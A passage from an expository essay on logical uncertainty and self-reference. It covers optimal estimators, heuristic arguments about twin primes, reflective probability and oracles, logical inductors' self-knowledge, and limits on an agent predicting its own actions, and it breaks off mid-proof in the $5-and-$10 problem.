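where ε(k) eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. (Kosoy also studies larger allowances.) Primality itself makes a poor example under this definition, because polynomial-time tests for it exist and an optimal estimator must essentially match them. Cryptography provides better ones. A one-way function is easy to calculate but hard to reverse, and from it one can construct a yes-or-no question about the input that no efficient program, seeing only the output, can answer noticeably better than by tossing a coin. The constant estimate 1/2 is then optimal.

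Optimal estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. For instance, among questions with an estimate between 20% and 25%, the share of true answers lies in that range to within a margin of order √ε, as long as such questions are common enough. Estimates can be added for mutually exclusive properties and multiplied for suitably independent ones. Kosoy also obtains well-defined estimates of whether x would have one property if it had another, even when x lacks the second, as long as that lack is hard enough to detect. Garrabrant and colleagues had left such questions about false suppositions open.

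Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist for every problem if they may use advice, a short text prepared in advance for each size. The text can be the best short program for that size, so the estimator is quick to use, but preparing the text may take an extreme amount of computation or even be impossible. A more practical result covers problems for which a program can efficiently generate questions along with unbiased estimates of their answers. For example, a program can multiply two random primes and record a fact about the smaller one. The estimator generates many such pairs, tries all short programs on them, and applies the one with the lowest squared error to the new question.

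### One question at each size

The definition fails for the remote digits of π, the example that started the subject. Suppose the only question at size k is whether the 10^k-th digit is a 7. An optimal estimator without advice must do about as well as a program that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". At every size, one of these programs has no error, so the estimator's error must shrink to almost nothing. In effect, it must calculate whether the digit is a 7. If no polynomial-time program can do that, no optimal estimator exists, so always answering 1/10 is not optimal.

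If about a tenth of these digits are sevens, a trader that always buys at 1/10 loses about as much on the other digits as it gains on the sevens, so a logical inductor can settle on that price here. Kosoy makes the comparison separately for each size, so averaging helps only at sizes where the population contains many different questions.

Kosoy also has doubts about giving probabilities to all sentences. A bet on the license plate can be settled by a test that takes a known amount of time. Nobody can say when a bet on "there are no odd perfect numbers" would be settled (a perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors). A bet on the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute, may never be settled.

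### Learning a pattern without a full model

A Bayesian forecaster usually needs a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to everything she will observe, which is hard when the source of those observations is more complicated than she is. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) replaces such hypotheses with partial ones, called incomplete models. Each is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

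In some bit sequences, every second bit copies the one before it, while the others follow no pattern that the forecaster can find. The rule "every second bit is a copy" is an incomplete model, and it corresponds to the set of all distributions under which it holds. Another incomplete model could be that each of three possible readings always has a probability of at least 10%, as happens if a faulty sensor gives a random reading 30% of the time. Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the true source satisfies.

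The proof generalizes the market used in logical induction. Suppose the forecaster has just seen the first bit of a pair and gives only a 60% probability that the second bit will match it. A gambler can pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the bits match and be certain to make 40 cents, without predicting any of the other bits. Kosoy's forecaster sets prices at which no gambler with a finite budget can make an infinite profit. If this gambler's profits could never exceed $20, the forecaster could make the mistake at most 50 times.

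The sequence could record the results of longer and longer calculations, although Kosoy writes about forecasting in general, not formal logic. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy does not analyze how much computation the forecaster needs.

### Counting twin primes by presuming independence

None of these methods describes how a mathematician responds to a good argument that falls short of a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that the mathematician Terence Tao stated in 2012. If we know of no connection between A and B, we estimate the probability that both are true by multiplying our probability estimates for each, and we revise the result if we find a connection.

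We can use the rule to estimate how many pairs of primes that differ by two lie between 10,000 and 10,100. A number of this size is prime with probability about 1/ln(10,000), or 0.109. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability 0.0118, so we would expect about 1.18 pairs among the hundred numbers.

The two events are connected, though. If x is odd, so is x + 2, and the chance that neither is divisible by 2 is 1/2 instead of 1/2 × 1/2. Divisibility by 3 works in the other direction. Independence would give a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 that neither number is divisible by 3, but this happens only if x leaves a remainder of 2, which has a chance of 1/3. Each prime contributes a correction of this kind:

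| Prime considered | Chance that it divides neither, if independent | Actual chance | Correction | Expected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | | | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 | 2.36 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 | 1.66 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 | 1.61 |

Accounting for further primes brings the estimate down to about 1.56, roughly 30% above where it started. The interval contains four pairs, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs fall at random with an average of 1.56 per interval, about 7% of intervals contain four or more, so this count is somewhat high but no reason to suspect that the estimate needs another correction.

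An overlooked connection can cause a much larger error than bad luck. As N grows, the expected number of twin primes below N grows without limit, so the presumption of independence gives the twin prime conjecture probability 1. But the same argument gives probability 1 to the claim that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x. One of any two neighboring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues accept that these probabilities measure only chance and leave out the possibility that someone will notice a new connection.

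They nevertheless think the rule applies widely. After sampling Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory, they estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this sort for more than 75% of the conjectures, though they advise readers not to take this figure too seriously.

### From informal arguments to an estimator

A program that checks proofs takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects it. Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator, an efficient program that takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. It should satisfy six conditions:

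- It estimates a known constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates.
- It respects proofs, so a proof that a quantity is at least 0 keeps the estimate at 0 or above.
- Irrelevant arguments leave the estimate unchanged.
- Repeating or reordering arguments has no effect.
- It multiplies estimates of quantities that no argument has connected.

Christiano and colleagues know of no estimator that satisfies all six, and the difficulty appears even in logical circuits with a few inputs. In one of their examples, the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does. Treating all gates as independent gives each earlier gate a 3/8 chance of being 1, so the output is 1 with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 = 30/64, or 47%. But the two earlier gates share an input, so they aren't independent, and checking all eight input combinations gives the correct probability of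 2/8, or 25%. Tracking correlations can reduce such errors, but the best general method the researchers found for this often produces "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

Valid arguments can also make an estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no information about which. The best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the error has doubled. Someone who chooses which arguments a heuristic estimator receives can therefore mislead it, much as Demski's manipulator misleads a Bayesian. Christiano and colleagues set a demanding goal for cases such as the twin primes because of this problem. Once the estimator has been given the good argument, no collection of further arguments should change its estimate much.

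A logical inductor would revise its probability for the twin prime conjecture in response to the argument above only after arguments of this kind had correctly predicted many other results.

### Errors that the estimator cannot foresee

Neyman continued the work on circuits in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposed a further condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

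One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any calculation, the estimate is 90, an average of 4.5 for each of the twenty digits. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs it is 78, the correct value. Just before the second proof, the expected value of the next estimate should be 90.5, the same as the current estimate, because if it were 90, the current estimate should already be 90.

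Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation. A related condition, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to assign zero correlation between its error on one quantity and its earlier estimates of others. If its estimates of Y tended to be too low when its estimate of X was high, adding a multiple of the estimate of X would improve them.

An estimator might satisfy the first condition by a trick, recognizing when it has to estimate its own later estimate and returning its present one. The conditions are also hard to use in designing an estimator, since applying them requires knowing how the estimator treats its own code. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version based on actual errors. In this version, an estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (truth − estimate) × X over a given distribution of problems is zero. Kosoy's theory has almost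 the same condition, but it allows the average to differ slightly from zero and must hold for every efficient program X.

Two test cases went badly. The first was estimating the average product of correlated, normally distributed quantities. Finding an accurate estimator that is linear in the predictors is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The second was estimating the permanent of a square table of numbers. To calculate the permanent, you pick one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply them, and add up the products over all such choices. The permanent is positive if all the entries are, but an estimator fitted to three simple predictors sometimes gave negative answers for such tables, though it was accurate on average. A natural alternative avoided this but was not accurate. Christiano and colleagues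 concluded that defining unpredictable errors by averages over a distribution was unlikely to succeed.

### How large the error is at a given time

Of these methods, only Kosoy's optimal estimators come with an inequality about error at each finite stage. In one version, the estimator's squared error can exceed a rival program's by at most M/(K + 1), where K measures the available computing resources and M depends on the rival. If M is 1,000, this bound is 1 at K = 999, which rules nothing out because the squared error between two numbers from 0 to 1 never exceeds 1. At K = 999,999 the bound is 0.001. The definition requires only that some M exist for each rival, so a user may not know whether the bound is informative at a given K. The inequality also limits error only relative to rivals, so an optimal estimator can still be inaccurate. In the cryptographic example, the estimate 1/2 is optimal,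 and its squared error is always 1/4.

Eisenstat's bounds use known numbers and hold at every stage, but they limit the probability assigned to a sentence, not the error in that probability. A sentence with a μ of 1% may still have probability 1% just before someone proves it. Kosoy's theorem for incomplete models guarantees convergence but doesn't show how far it has progressed at a given stage.

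A heuristic argument gives an estimate and an error margin immediately, though no theorem guarantees either. Let N be a billion. About one in a billion numbers near e^N is prime, so there should be about 1,000 primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N. Christiano and colleagues are quite confident that the true count is between 500 and 2,000. If primes of this size were distributed at random, the count would typically differ from 1,000 by only about 32, so chance alone is very unlikely to put it outside that range. An undiscovered regularity in the primes could still do so, and proving the range correct may require checking the numbers one by one, which is far beyond any computer.

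## What a reasoner can know about its own current probabilities

A computable method's probabilities are numbers that a program outputs, so arithmetic can express statements about them. A reasoner that gives a probability to every sentence of arithmetic must therefore give some to sentences about its own probabilities. This is easy in most cases, since the reasoner has access to those numbers, but a diagonal sentence sets a limit. Let H be the sentence "my probability for this sentence is now below 1/2". The recipe in the first section produces H when the property F is "now receives a probability below 1/2 from this reasoner".

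### Why no reasoner can be right about H

Suppose a reasoner gives probability 1 to every truth about its current probabilities and 0 to every falsehood. Let H be the sentence "The reasoner's current probability for H is below 1/2." If the reasoner's probability for H is below 1/2, then H is true and its probability should have been 1. If the probability is 1/2 or more, then H is false and its probability should have been 0. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no such reasoner exists.

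The proof assumes nothing about computing time or coherence, so it applies even to a reasoner with unlimited time, as long as that reasoner can express H and gives it a definite probability. It also shows that this probability is always off by at least 1/2. A probability of 0.4 makes H true and is off by 0.6, while a probability of 0.7 makes H false and is off by 0.7. The error is smallest when the probability is exactly 1/2.

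A weaker requirement would let the reasoner give H any probability, provided it knows what that probability is. A coherent reasoner cannot meet this requirement either. Suppose it gives H a probability of 0.4 and is certain of this. It is then certain that H's probability is below 1/2, which is provably equivalent to H, so by coherence H must have probability 1 rather than 0.4. If it instead gives H a probability of 1/2 and is certain of this, it must be certain that H is false, so H must have probability 0. The first argument rules out every value below 1/2, and the second rules out every value of 1/2 or more.

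A similar argument defeats a rule that many philosophers find natural: "if I am certain of A, then I am certain that I am certain of A". *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) adds this rule to a minimal set of axioms, under which anything provable has probability 1, and derives a contradiction. The proof uses a relative of H, the sentence K, "I am not certain of this sentence":

1. The definition of K is provable, so the reasoner is certain that if it is certain of K, then K is false.
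2. Suppose it is certain of K. By the rule, it is certain that it is certain of K, and by step 1 it is then certain that K is false. It cannot be certain of both K and "not K", so it is not certain of K.
3. This is what K states, so we have proved K. Anything provable has probability 1, so the reasoner is certain of K after all.

Step 3 works only because the reasoner is certain of whatever follows from the rule. The result does not settle whether a reasoner's certainties could obey the rule without the reasoner being certain that they do.

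### Knowing a probability to within an open interval

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a weaker demand that a coherent reasoner can meet. According to an extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they were looking for a way round Tarski's theorem. A common response to the theorem is to discuss the truth of a language's sentences only in a second, richer language. Another is to accept that sentences such as the liar ("this sentence is false") are neither true nor false, but then many properties of practical interest are also undefined, and there is no way within the language to test which sentences are undefined. The four researchers instead gave the language a symbol for its own probability function.

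Adding a symbol does not by itself produce self-knowledge. *Walkthrough of definability of truth*, a reader's guide to the paper, distinguishes the function P, which assigns the probabilities, from the symbol "P", which appears in sentences. Without a further condition, a coherent P could give a sentence A probability 1 and give "P(A) = 1" probability 0. The reflection principle connects the two. For every sentence A and all fractions a and b,

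if a < P(A) < b, then P("a < P(A) < b") = 1.

For example, if A has probability 0.42, the reasoner is certain that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.45, and also between 0.4199 and 0.4201.

This forces P(H) to be 1/2. If P(H) were 0.4, for example, it would lie strictly between 0.3 and 0.5, so the reasoner would be certain that P(H) is below 1/2. That is equivalent to H, so P(H) would have to be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(H) were 0.6, the reasoner would be certain that it lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and P(H) would have to be 0. At 1/2, the reasoner is certain that P(H) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but every open interval containing 1/2 includes numbers on both sides of it. The principle therefore never makes the reasoner certain whether P(H) is below 1/2.

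H is false, because P(H) is exactly 1/2, not below it. The reasoner gives H even odds although it knows P(H) to within any margin, however small. Each model from the earlier sections has its own value for the symbol "P(H)". In almost all of them, this value differs from 1/2 by less than any ordinary fraction. It is below 1/2 in models with half of the total weight, and at least 1/2 in the rest.

Conversely, if the reasoner gives any positive probability to "P(A) is at least a and at most b", then that statement is true. If P(A) were below a, for example, the reasoner would be certain that P(A) lies in some interval entirely below a, and so would give the statement probability 0.

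### Finding such probabilities, and why no program can

The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed point, as the logical induction algorithm does for its prices. To see how this works for H alone, suppose the reasoner believes that the symbol "P(H)" has the value p, and then assigns H a new probability consistent with that belief. If p is below 1/2, the new probability must be 1. If p is above 1/2, it must be 0. If p is exactly 1/2, the reflection principle doesn't settle whether P(H) counts as below 1/2, so the new probability can be any number from 0 to 1. The graph of these answers is flat at height 1, drops vertically at p = 1/2, and is then flat at height 0. The reasoner describes itself correctly when the new probability equals p, which happens only halfway down the drop. If we required exact self-knowledge, the only answer at p = 1/2 would be 0, so the graph would jump from 1 to 0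 and the new probability would never equal p.

The full proof treats all sentences at once. Take a theory T in the original language and consider every coherent assignment over the extended language that gives the axioms of T probability 1. For each such assignment P, list all the sentences "a < P(A) < b" that are true of it, and let f(P) be the set of assignments that give the whole list probability 1. A P that belongs to f(P) satisfies the reflection principle. Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to functions whose values are sets, guarantees such a P under three conditions:

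- f(P) is never empty. The axioms of T say nothing about the new symbol, so we can take any model of T and let the symbol stand for P.
- f(P) contains every mixture of its members. If two assignments are certain of the list, so is any mixture of them.
- Membership survives limits. Suppose that P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on converge to P, that Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on converge to Q, and that each Q belongs to f of the P with the same number. If P(A) lies strictly between a and b, so do all but finitely many of the earlier values. All but finitely many of the Qs are then certain of "a < P(A) < b", so their limit Q is certain of it too.

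Strict inequalities matter in the last condition because the numbers 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on are all below 1/2, but their limit is 1/2.

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable P exists but doesn't give a way to calculate it. If T includes PA, no program can calculate P, because P is coherent.

This reasoner is also limited in what it can believe about its own self-knowledge. The forum post *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* distinguishes the "outer" principle above from an "inner" version stated in the reasoner's own language. It shows that a coherent P that satisfies the outer principle must give probability 0 to the conjunction of its own coherence and the inner principle. As with the rule about certainty, a reasoner may conform to a principle without being able to consistently believe that it does.

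### Oracles that answer at random on the boundary

Two years later, *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) moved the question from sentences to programs. Its motivating example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with access to each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. Even if both could predict correctly, no pair of choices would be stable, because the losing player would always switch.

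An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle takes a program M and a fraction p and reports whether M returns 1 with a probability above p, where M may itself consult the oracle. It must meet these conditions whenever M is sure to finish with an output of 0 or 1:

- If the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1.
- If the probability is below p, the oracle answers 0.
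- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

H then becomes a program that asks the oracle whether H returns 1 with a probability above 1/2, and returns the opposite of the answer. If H returned 1 with probability 0.6, the oracle would always answer 1 and H would always return 0. If the probability were 0.4, the oracle would always answer 0 and H would always return 1. The only consistent probability is 1/2, at which the oracle can answer by tossing a fair coin. This probability is correct because the coin makes H return 1 on half of its runs. For a sentence, a probability of 1/2 is always off by 1/2, since the sentence is either true or false.

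The program can learn its own probability to any desired precision. The oracle always answers 1 at a threshold of 0.499 and 0 at a threshold of 0.501, but a single answer at a threshold of exactly 0.5 gives the program no information.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single reflective oracle exists for all programs, again using Kakutani's theorem. Their fixed point consists of the oracle's odds on every question and every program's probability of returning 1. Each program's probability must equal the average of the probabilities that follow its possible next steps, and when a step consults the oracle, the oracle's odds set the weights in that average. The proof also covers programs that may run forever. If a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, the oracle answers as if the remaining 0.2 were divided in some fixed way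 between the two outputs.

A program can use the oracle to choose the better of two actions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The program describes a coin that lands on 1 with probability (0.75 − 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375 and queries the oracle about whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is no, so the program takes action 0. When the payoffs depend on other programs that choose in the same way, the programs' choices form a Nash equilibrium (no player can gain by changing only its own strategy) if and only if the oracle meets its conditions on their queries. In Matching Pennies, each player then chooses heads with probability 1/2.

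### Predictors that belong to their own set of hypotheses

Reflective oracles also help with a problem in learning. A Bayesian forecaster can learn how the world behaves if it gives the true hypothesis a positive starting probability, a condition called having a grain of truth. This is hard to arrange if the world contains the forecaster, because the forecaster is usually more complex than any of its hypotheses.

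Solomonoff induction is the best-known example. It predicts a sequence of bits by mixing the predictions of all programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Its predictions are only limit-computable, so no program can compute them. Giving the programs an ordinary oracle doesn't help, because computing the mixture then requires a stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, however, a program that consults the oracle can make the best predictions for the class of all such programs, so the predictor is among its own hypotheses.

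*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, uses such oracles to construct a class of limit-computable strategies that have a grain of truth in every computable game. Some of these strategies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't initially know which game they are playing.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply the same idea to agents that make predictions about a "universe" containing both themselves and their surroundings. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, which the next section takes up. Its starting probabilities cover all computable universes and favor simple ones. They state two main results:

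- With a reflective oracle, these agents have a grain of truth, so their predictions of one another converge to the true probabilities.
- Agents with a grain of truth converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's behavior is the best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself and how its behavior correlates with that of others.

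The agents also expect others to resemble them, because they favor simple universes and one program that describes two similar agents is shorter than two separate programs.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, returns to plain prediction, where it is easier to see what access to one's own probabilities is worth. In the earlier example of a sequence whose every second bit copies the one before it, ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the copying. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed this in 2011 by using the predictor's own forecasts to choose the other bits. (A version that rescales the forecasts to add up to 1 does learn such rules.)

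Kusum's reflective predictor cannot fail in this way. Its class includes a hypothesis that copies the predictor's own forecasts except at every second bit, where it predicts a copy with certainty. An ordinary predictor might not have this hypothesis in its class, because the hypothesis uses the predictor's own forecasts. Since the reflective predictor does, the probability it gives to the bits seen so far can fall below the hypothesis's probability only by a fixed factor. Each time the predictor gives the copy a probability of only 60%, it loses a factor of 1/0.6 to the hypothesis, so if the fixed factor is 2^100, this can happen at most 135 times.

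The main theorem covers rules that set lower and upper bounds on the probability that the next bit is a 1. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the bounds. If the true source obeys them, then

2 × (expected total of the squared distances between forecasts and bounds) ≤ (K + C) × ln 2,

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. The total covers the whole infinite sequence, so the distances must shrink to 0 with probability 1. If K + C is 100, the predictor misses the permitted range by more than 0.1 at most 3,466 times on average. Kosoy's theorem on incomplete models allows more general rules but gives no such number. The value of C is unknown in practice, though, and the predictor needs an oracle that no program can supply.

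Kusum also proves that the forecasts are unbiased on every sequence. When the forecasts are weighted by any continuous, computable function of their value, the weighted average of the errors (outcome minus forecast) tends to 0 if the total weight grows without limit.

We can apply this to the case where each bit is a version of H. Let each bit be 1 if the predictor, at that moment, assigns probability below 1/2 to its being 1, and 0 otherwise. If infinitely many forecasts were below 0.4, we could give these weight and reduce it gradually to zero at 0.45. Every bit with nonzero weight would be 1, so the average error would stay above 0.55, which contradicts the theorem. The same argument rules out infinitely many forecasts above 0.6, and it works for any other margin around 1/2. The forecasts must therefore converge to 1/2.

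In a final theorem, Kusum constructs a predictor that is as good as the original, up to a constant factor, and whose forecasts suffice to compute every hypothesis in its class. It stores each hypothesis's probabilities in its forecasts for what follows particular strings, such as four 1s and a 0. Any one sequence can start with at most one of these strings, so the predictor may never make the forecasts that reveal a given hypothesis. It is an open question whether the original predictor's forecasts also suffice to compute every hypothesis.

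### What a logical inductor knows about today's prices

A logical inductor can be computed without an oracle, but its self-knowledge is approximate and takes time to learn. Garrabrant and colleagues prove several theorems about this self-knowledge for theories, such as PA, that can describe computations.

The introspection theorem resembles the reflection principle with a margin at each end of the interval. Let A_1, A_2, ... be a sequence of sentences that a program can list efficiently, and let P_n(A_n) be the price of the nth sentence on day n. Choose bounds a_n and b_n, which may depend continuously on the prices, and margins δ_n that shrink to 0. Then there are errors ε_n, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

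- If P_n(A_n) is between a_n + δ_n and b_n − δ_n, the price of "a_n < P_n(A_n) < b_n" is above 1 − ε_n.
- If P_n(A_n) is outside the range from a_n − δ_n to b_n + δ_n, the price of that statement is below ε_n.

Suppose the bounds are 0.3 and 0.5 and the margin ε_n has shrunk to 0.01. If today's price of A_n is 0.42, the market assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that this price is within the bounds. If the price is 0.52, the market assigns that claim a probability near 0. If the price is 0.497, the theorem doesn't apply, because the price is within 0.01 of a bound. Like the criterion, the theorem does not constrain any single day, because on early days ε_n can be 1 or more, and the inequalities then hold for any prices.

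H also becomes a sequence, where H_n is the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". The paradox resistance theorem shows that the price of H_n on day n converges to 50 cents. If 50 cents is replaced by any other threshold strictly between $0 and $1, the price converges to that threshold.

Trading keeps the price of H_n near 50 cents. A share in H_n will pay $1 if today's price is below 50 cents, so a trader who understands the sentence wants to buy below 50 cents and sell above it. Trades must vary continuously with prices, so suppose this trader buys 100 × (0.5 − p) shares at a price of p dollars near 50 cents, while a less informed trader values the share at 90 cents and buys 0.9 − p. Their total demand is zero at a price of about 50.4 cents, or about 50.04 cents if the first trader reacts ten times as sharply. In both cases H_n is false and the less informed trader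 loses its money. As such traders lose influence and others react more sharply, the price gets closer to 50 cents. In the earlier picture, an increasingly steep slope replaces the vertical drop.

Eventually the price is so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. It cannot always fall on the same side, because a trader could then profit. Another theorem implies that the share of true sentences among H_1 to H_n keeps returning to values arbitrarily close to 1/2. With a threshold of 80 cents, the share keeps returning to values close to 80%, so the price must often be just below the threshold.

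Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who owns a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you become confident that the claim is true, your probability rises above 80%, which would make the claim false. If you become confident that it is false, your probability drops below 80%, which would make it true. As 10am approaches, your probability moves in smaller and smaller swings around 80%, until you can't predict the scanner's reading.

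A logical inductor still estimates its own prices well. For any efficiently listed sequence of sentences, the difference between today's price of A_n and the market's expected value for that price tends to 0. For H_n, the expected value is about 50 cents, which is correct to within a shrinking error, but the market cannot determine which side of 50 cents the price is on.

### Trusting later prices

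Ordinary probability theory requires some trust in one's future beliefs. If a detective thinks tomorrow's evidence is equally likely to raise her suspicion of Miss Scarlet to 90% or lower it to 30%, her suspicion today must be 60%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a similar result for a reasoner that learns by calculating. Let f(n) be a day later than n, such as day 2n. As n grows, the difference between the probability the reasoner gives A_n on day n and the probability it then expects to give A_n on day f(n) tends to 0. Once the reasoner has learned the pattern, it will not give a sentence a probability of 30% while expecting to give it 70% later.

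Roughly, the self-trust theorem is that the market's probability for a sentence, given that the sentence's later price will be above 95 cents, is at least 95%, even if its price today is low. Taken literally, this fails for a version of H. Let J_n be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the price on that day will be 50 cents or more, J_n is false, so its probability given that price should be 0, but the rough statement would make it at least 50%.

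The theorem therefore replaces the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a weight w that depends continuously on the later price. The weight is 0 up to p, rises evenly to 1 at p + δ_n, and stays there. The theorem states that on day n,

expected value of (w if A_n is true, otherwise 0) ≥ p × (expected value of w) − an error that tends to 0.

For J_n with p = 1/2, the left side is 0, because J_n is false whenever w is positive. The inequality still holds because the later price will exceed 50 cents by so little, if at all, that the expected weight also tends to 0. The reasoner can thus trust its later self in general and still expect to outdo it on a paradoxical sentence like J_n. It would give J_n a very low probability if it learned that the later price will be exactly 50 cents, but about 1/2 if it learned only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents.

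### The answer arrives after the day has passed

Suppose the price of H_1000 on day 1,000 is 50.04 cents. The price is the result of a finite calculation, so PA proves that H_1000 is false. The deductive process will eventually list the proof, and the price of H_1000 will then tend to 0. If the price on day 1,000 had been 49.96 cents, later prices would tend to $1.

This need not happen on day 1,001. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sentence "easy" after its day, but only for someone with enough computing power to calculate that day's price precisely. An efficient trader may not have time to do this until much later. Meanwhile, the reasoner faces the same question about its current price. On day 5,000 it may have settled H_n for many earlier days, but the prices of H_5000, H_6000 and H_7000 are all still close to 50 cents, because the market's expected prices for those days are near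 50 cents.

The probabilities from 2013 do not update from day to day. Under the reflection principle, H is false but its probability stays at 1/2.

*Self-referential probability theory*, a post to an online discussion group, had proposed that a system with probabilities about itself might learn its way up the Tarski hierarchy over time. Each language in this hierarchy can define truth for the languages below it, but not for itself. Logical inductors do something similar with days in place of languages. Later prices settle what was uncertain about earlier ones, but on each new day the reasoner cannot tell whether its price for that day's H is above or below 50 cents.

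## Whether an agent can predict its own action before it acts

If an agent turns left exactly when it gives "I will turn left" a probability below 1/2, then no probability it gives can be right, as with the sentence H from the previous section. Few agents work like this, and people predict their own actions all the time. For example, someone offered a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill knows that she will take the $10.

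Three arguments nevertheless show that there are limits to what an agent can know about its next action. They concern computation, proof and conditional probability, and they apply to different kinds of agent.

### A program that does the opposite

No program can read the code of any agent and always predict the agent's next action correctly. If such a predictor existed, we could write an agent that runs it on the agent's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. (A program can refer to its own code by the same device that lets a diagonal sentence refer to itself.) If the predictor answers "left", for example, the agent turns right, so the prediction is wrong.

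Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* gives a human version. A machine predicts people's actions with 99% accuracy, provided they do not see its predictions. Bob is a rebel who refrains from an action if told he is at least 50% likely to do it, and does it if told the probability is lower. If researchers ask the machine what Bob will do after they show him its answer, no answer it gives can be right.

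The contradiction requires a predictor that is always right, a person who always defies predictions, and a prediction that reaches him before he acts. Any two of these can occur together. For example, the machine could show Bob "left" and put a correct prediction of "right" in a sealed envelope. An agent that predicts itself can't keep the prediction hidden from itself in this way if the prediction feeds into its choice. But the contradiction arises only if the agent also always defies its predictions, and that depends on how its designer wrote it.

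### No general shortcut to a decision

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) uses a similar argument to explain why our decisions feel open to us even if physics determines them. He treats a decider as a program that answers yes-or-no questions. Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can tell, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will ever answer.

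Real decisions usually have deadlines, however. If silence at the deadline counts as "no", one can always find out what a decider will say by running it until then. Lloyd therefore asks whether a general method could be quicker, and he adapts a proof that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965:

1. Number all the deciders and all the questions. Give each decider T steps to answer, where T grows with the length of its code and of the question.
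2. Suppose a program could predict every decider's answer to every question within the same T steps.
3. Build a decider that takes question number k, predicts how decider number k would answer it, and gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so this decider also meets the deadline. It is therefore on the list, say as number m.
4. Put question m to it. It predicts its own answer and then gives the opposite one, so the prediction was wrong.

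Any general method of prediction must therefore take longer than T steps for some decisions. Lloyd concludes that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand without in effect simulating the whole process that leads to it, which takes at least as much effort as deciding.

Lloyd's conclusion is stronger than the theorem, which shows only that any method that works for every decider must sometimes be slow. A particular decider may still be easy to predict. Lloyd mentions that he used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe for a long time, while his wife knew that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos. If a program calculates for an hour and then takes the $10 whatever the result, anyone who reads its last line can predict its choice at once. The theorem is also about the number of steps rather than seconds, so an observer with a faster computer can finish simulating a decider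 before it decides.

### How an agent can prove that it should take $5

The argument from proof concerns agents that know exactly how they and their surroundings work. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, illustrates it with a choice between $5 and $10. The agent is a program whose only goal is to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own code and the code of its "universe", which pays out whatever amount the agent takes.

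The agent spends a long time searching for proofs in PA of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds a proof where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

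1. Suppose PA proves S. The agent eventually finds the proof, and since $5 is more than nothing, it takes the $5.
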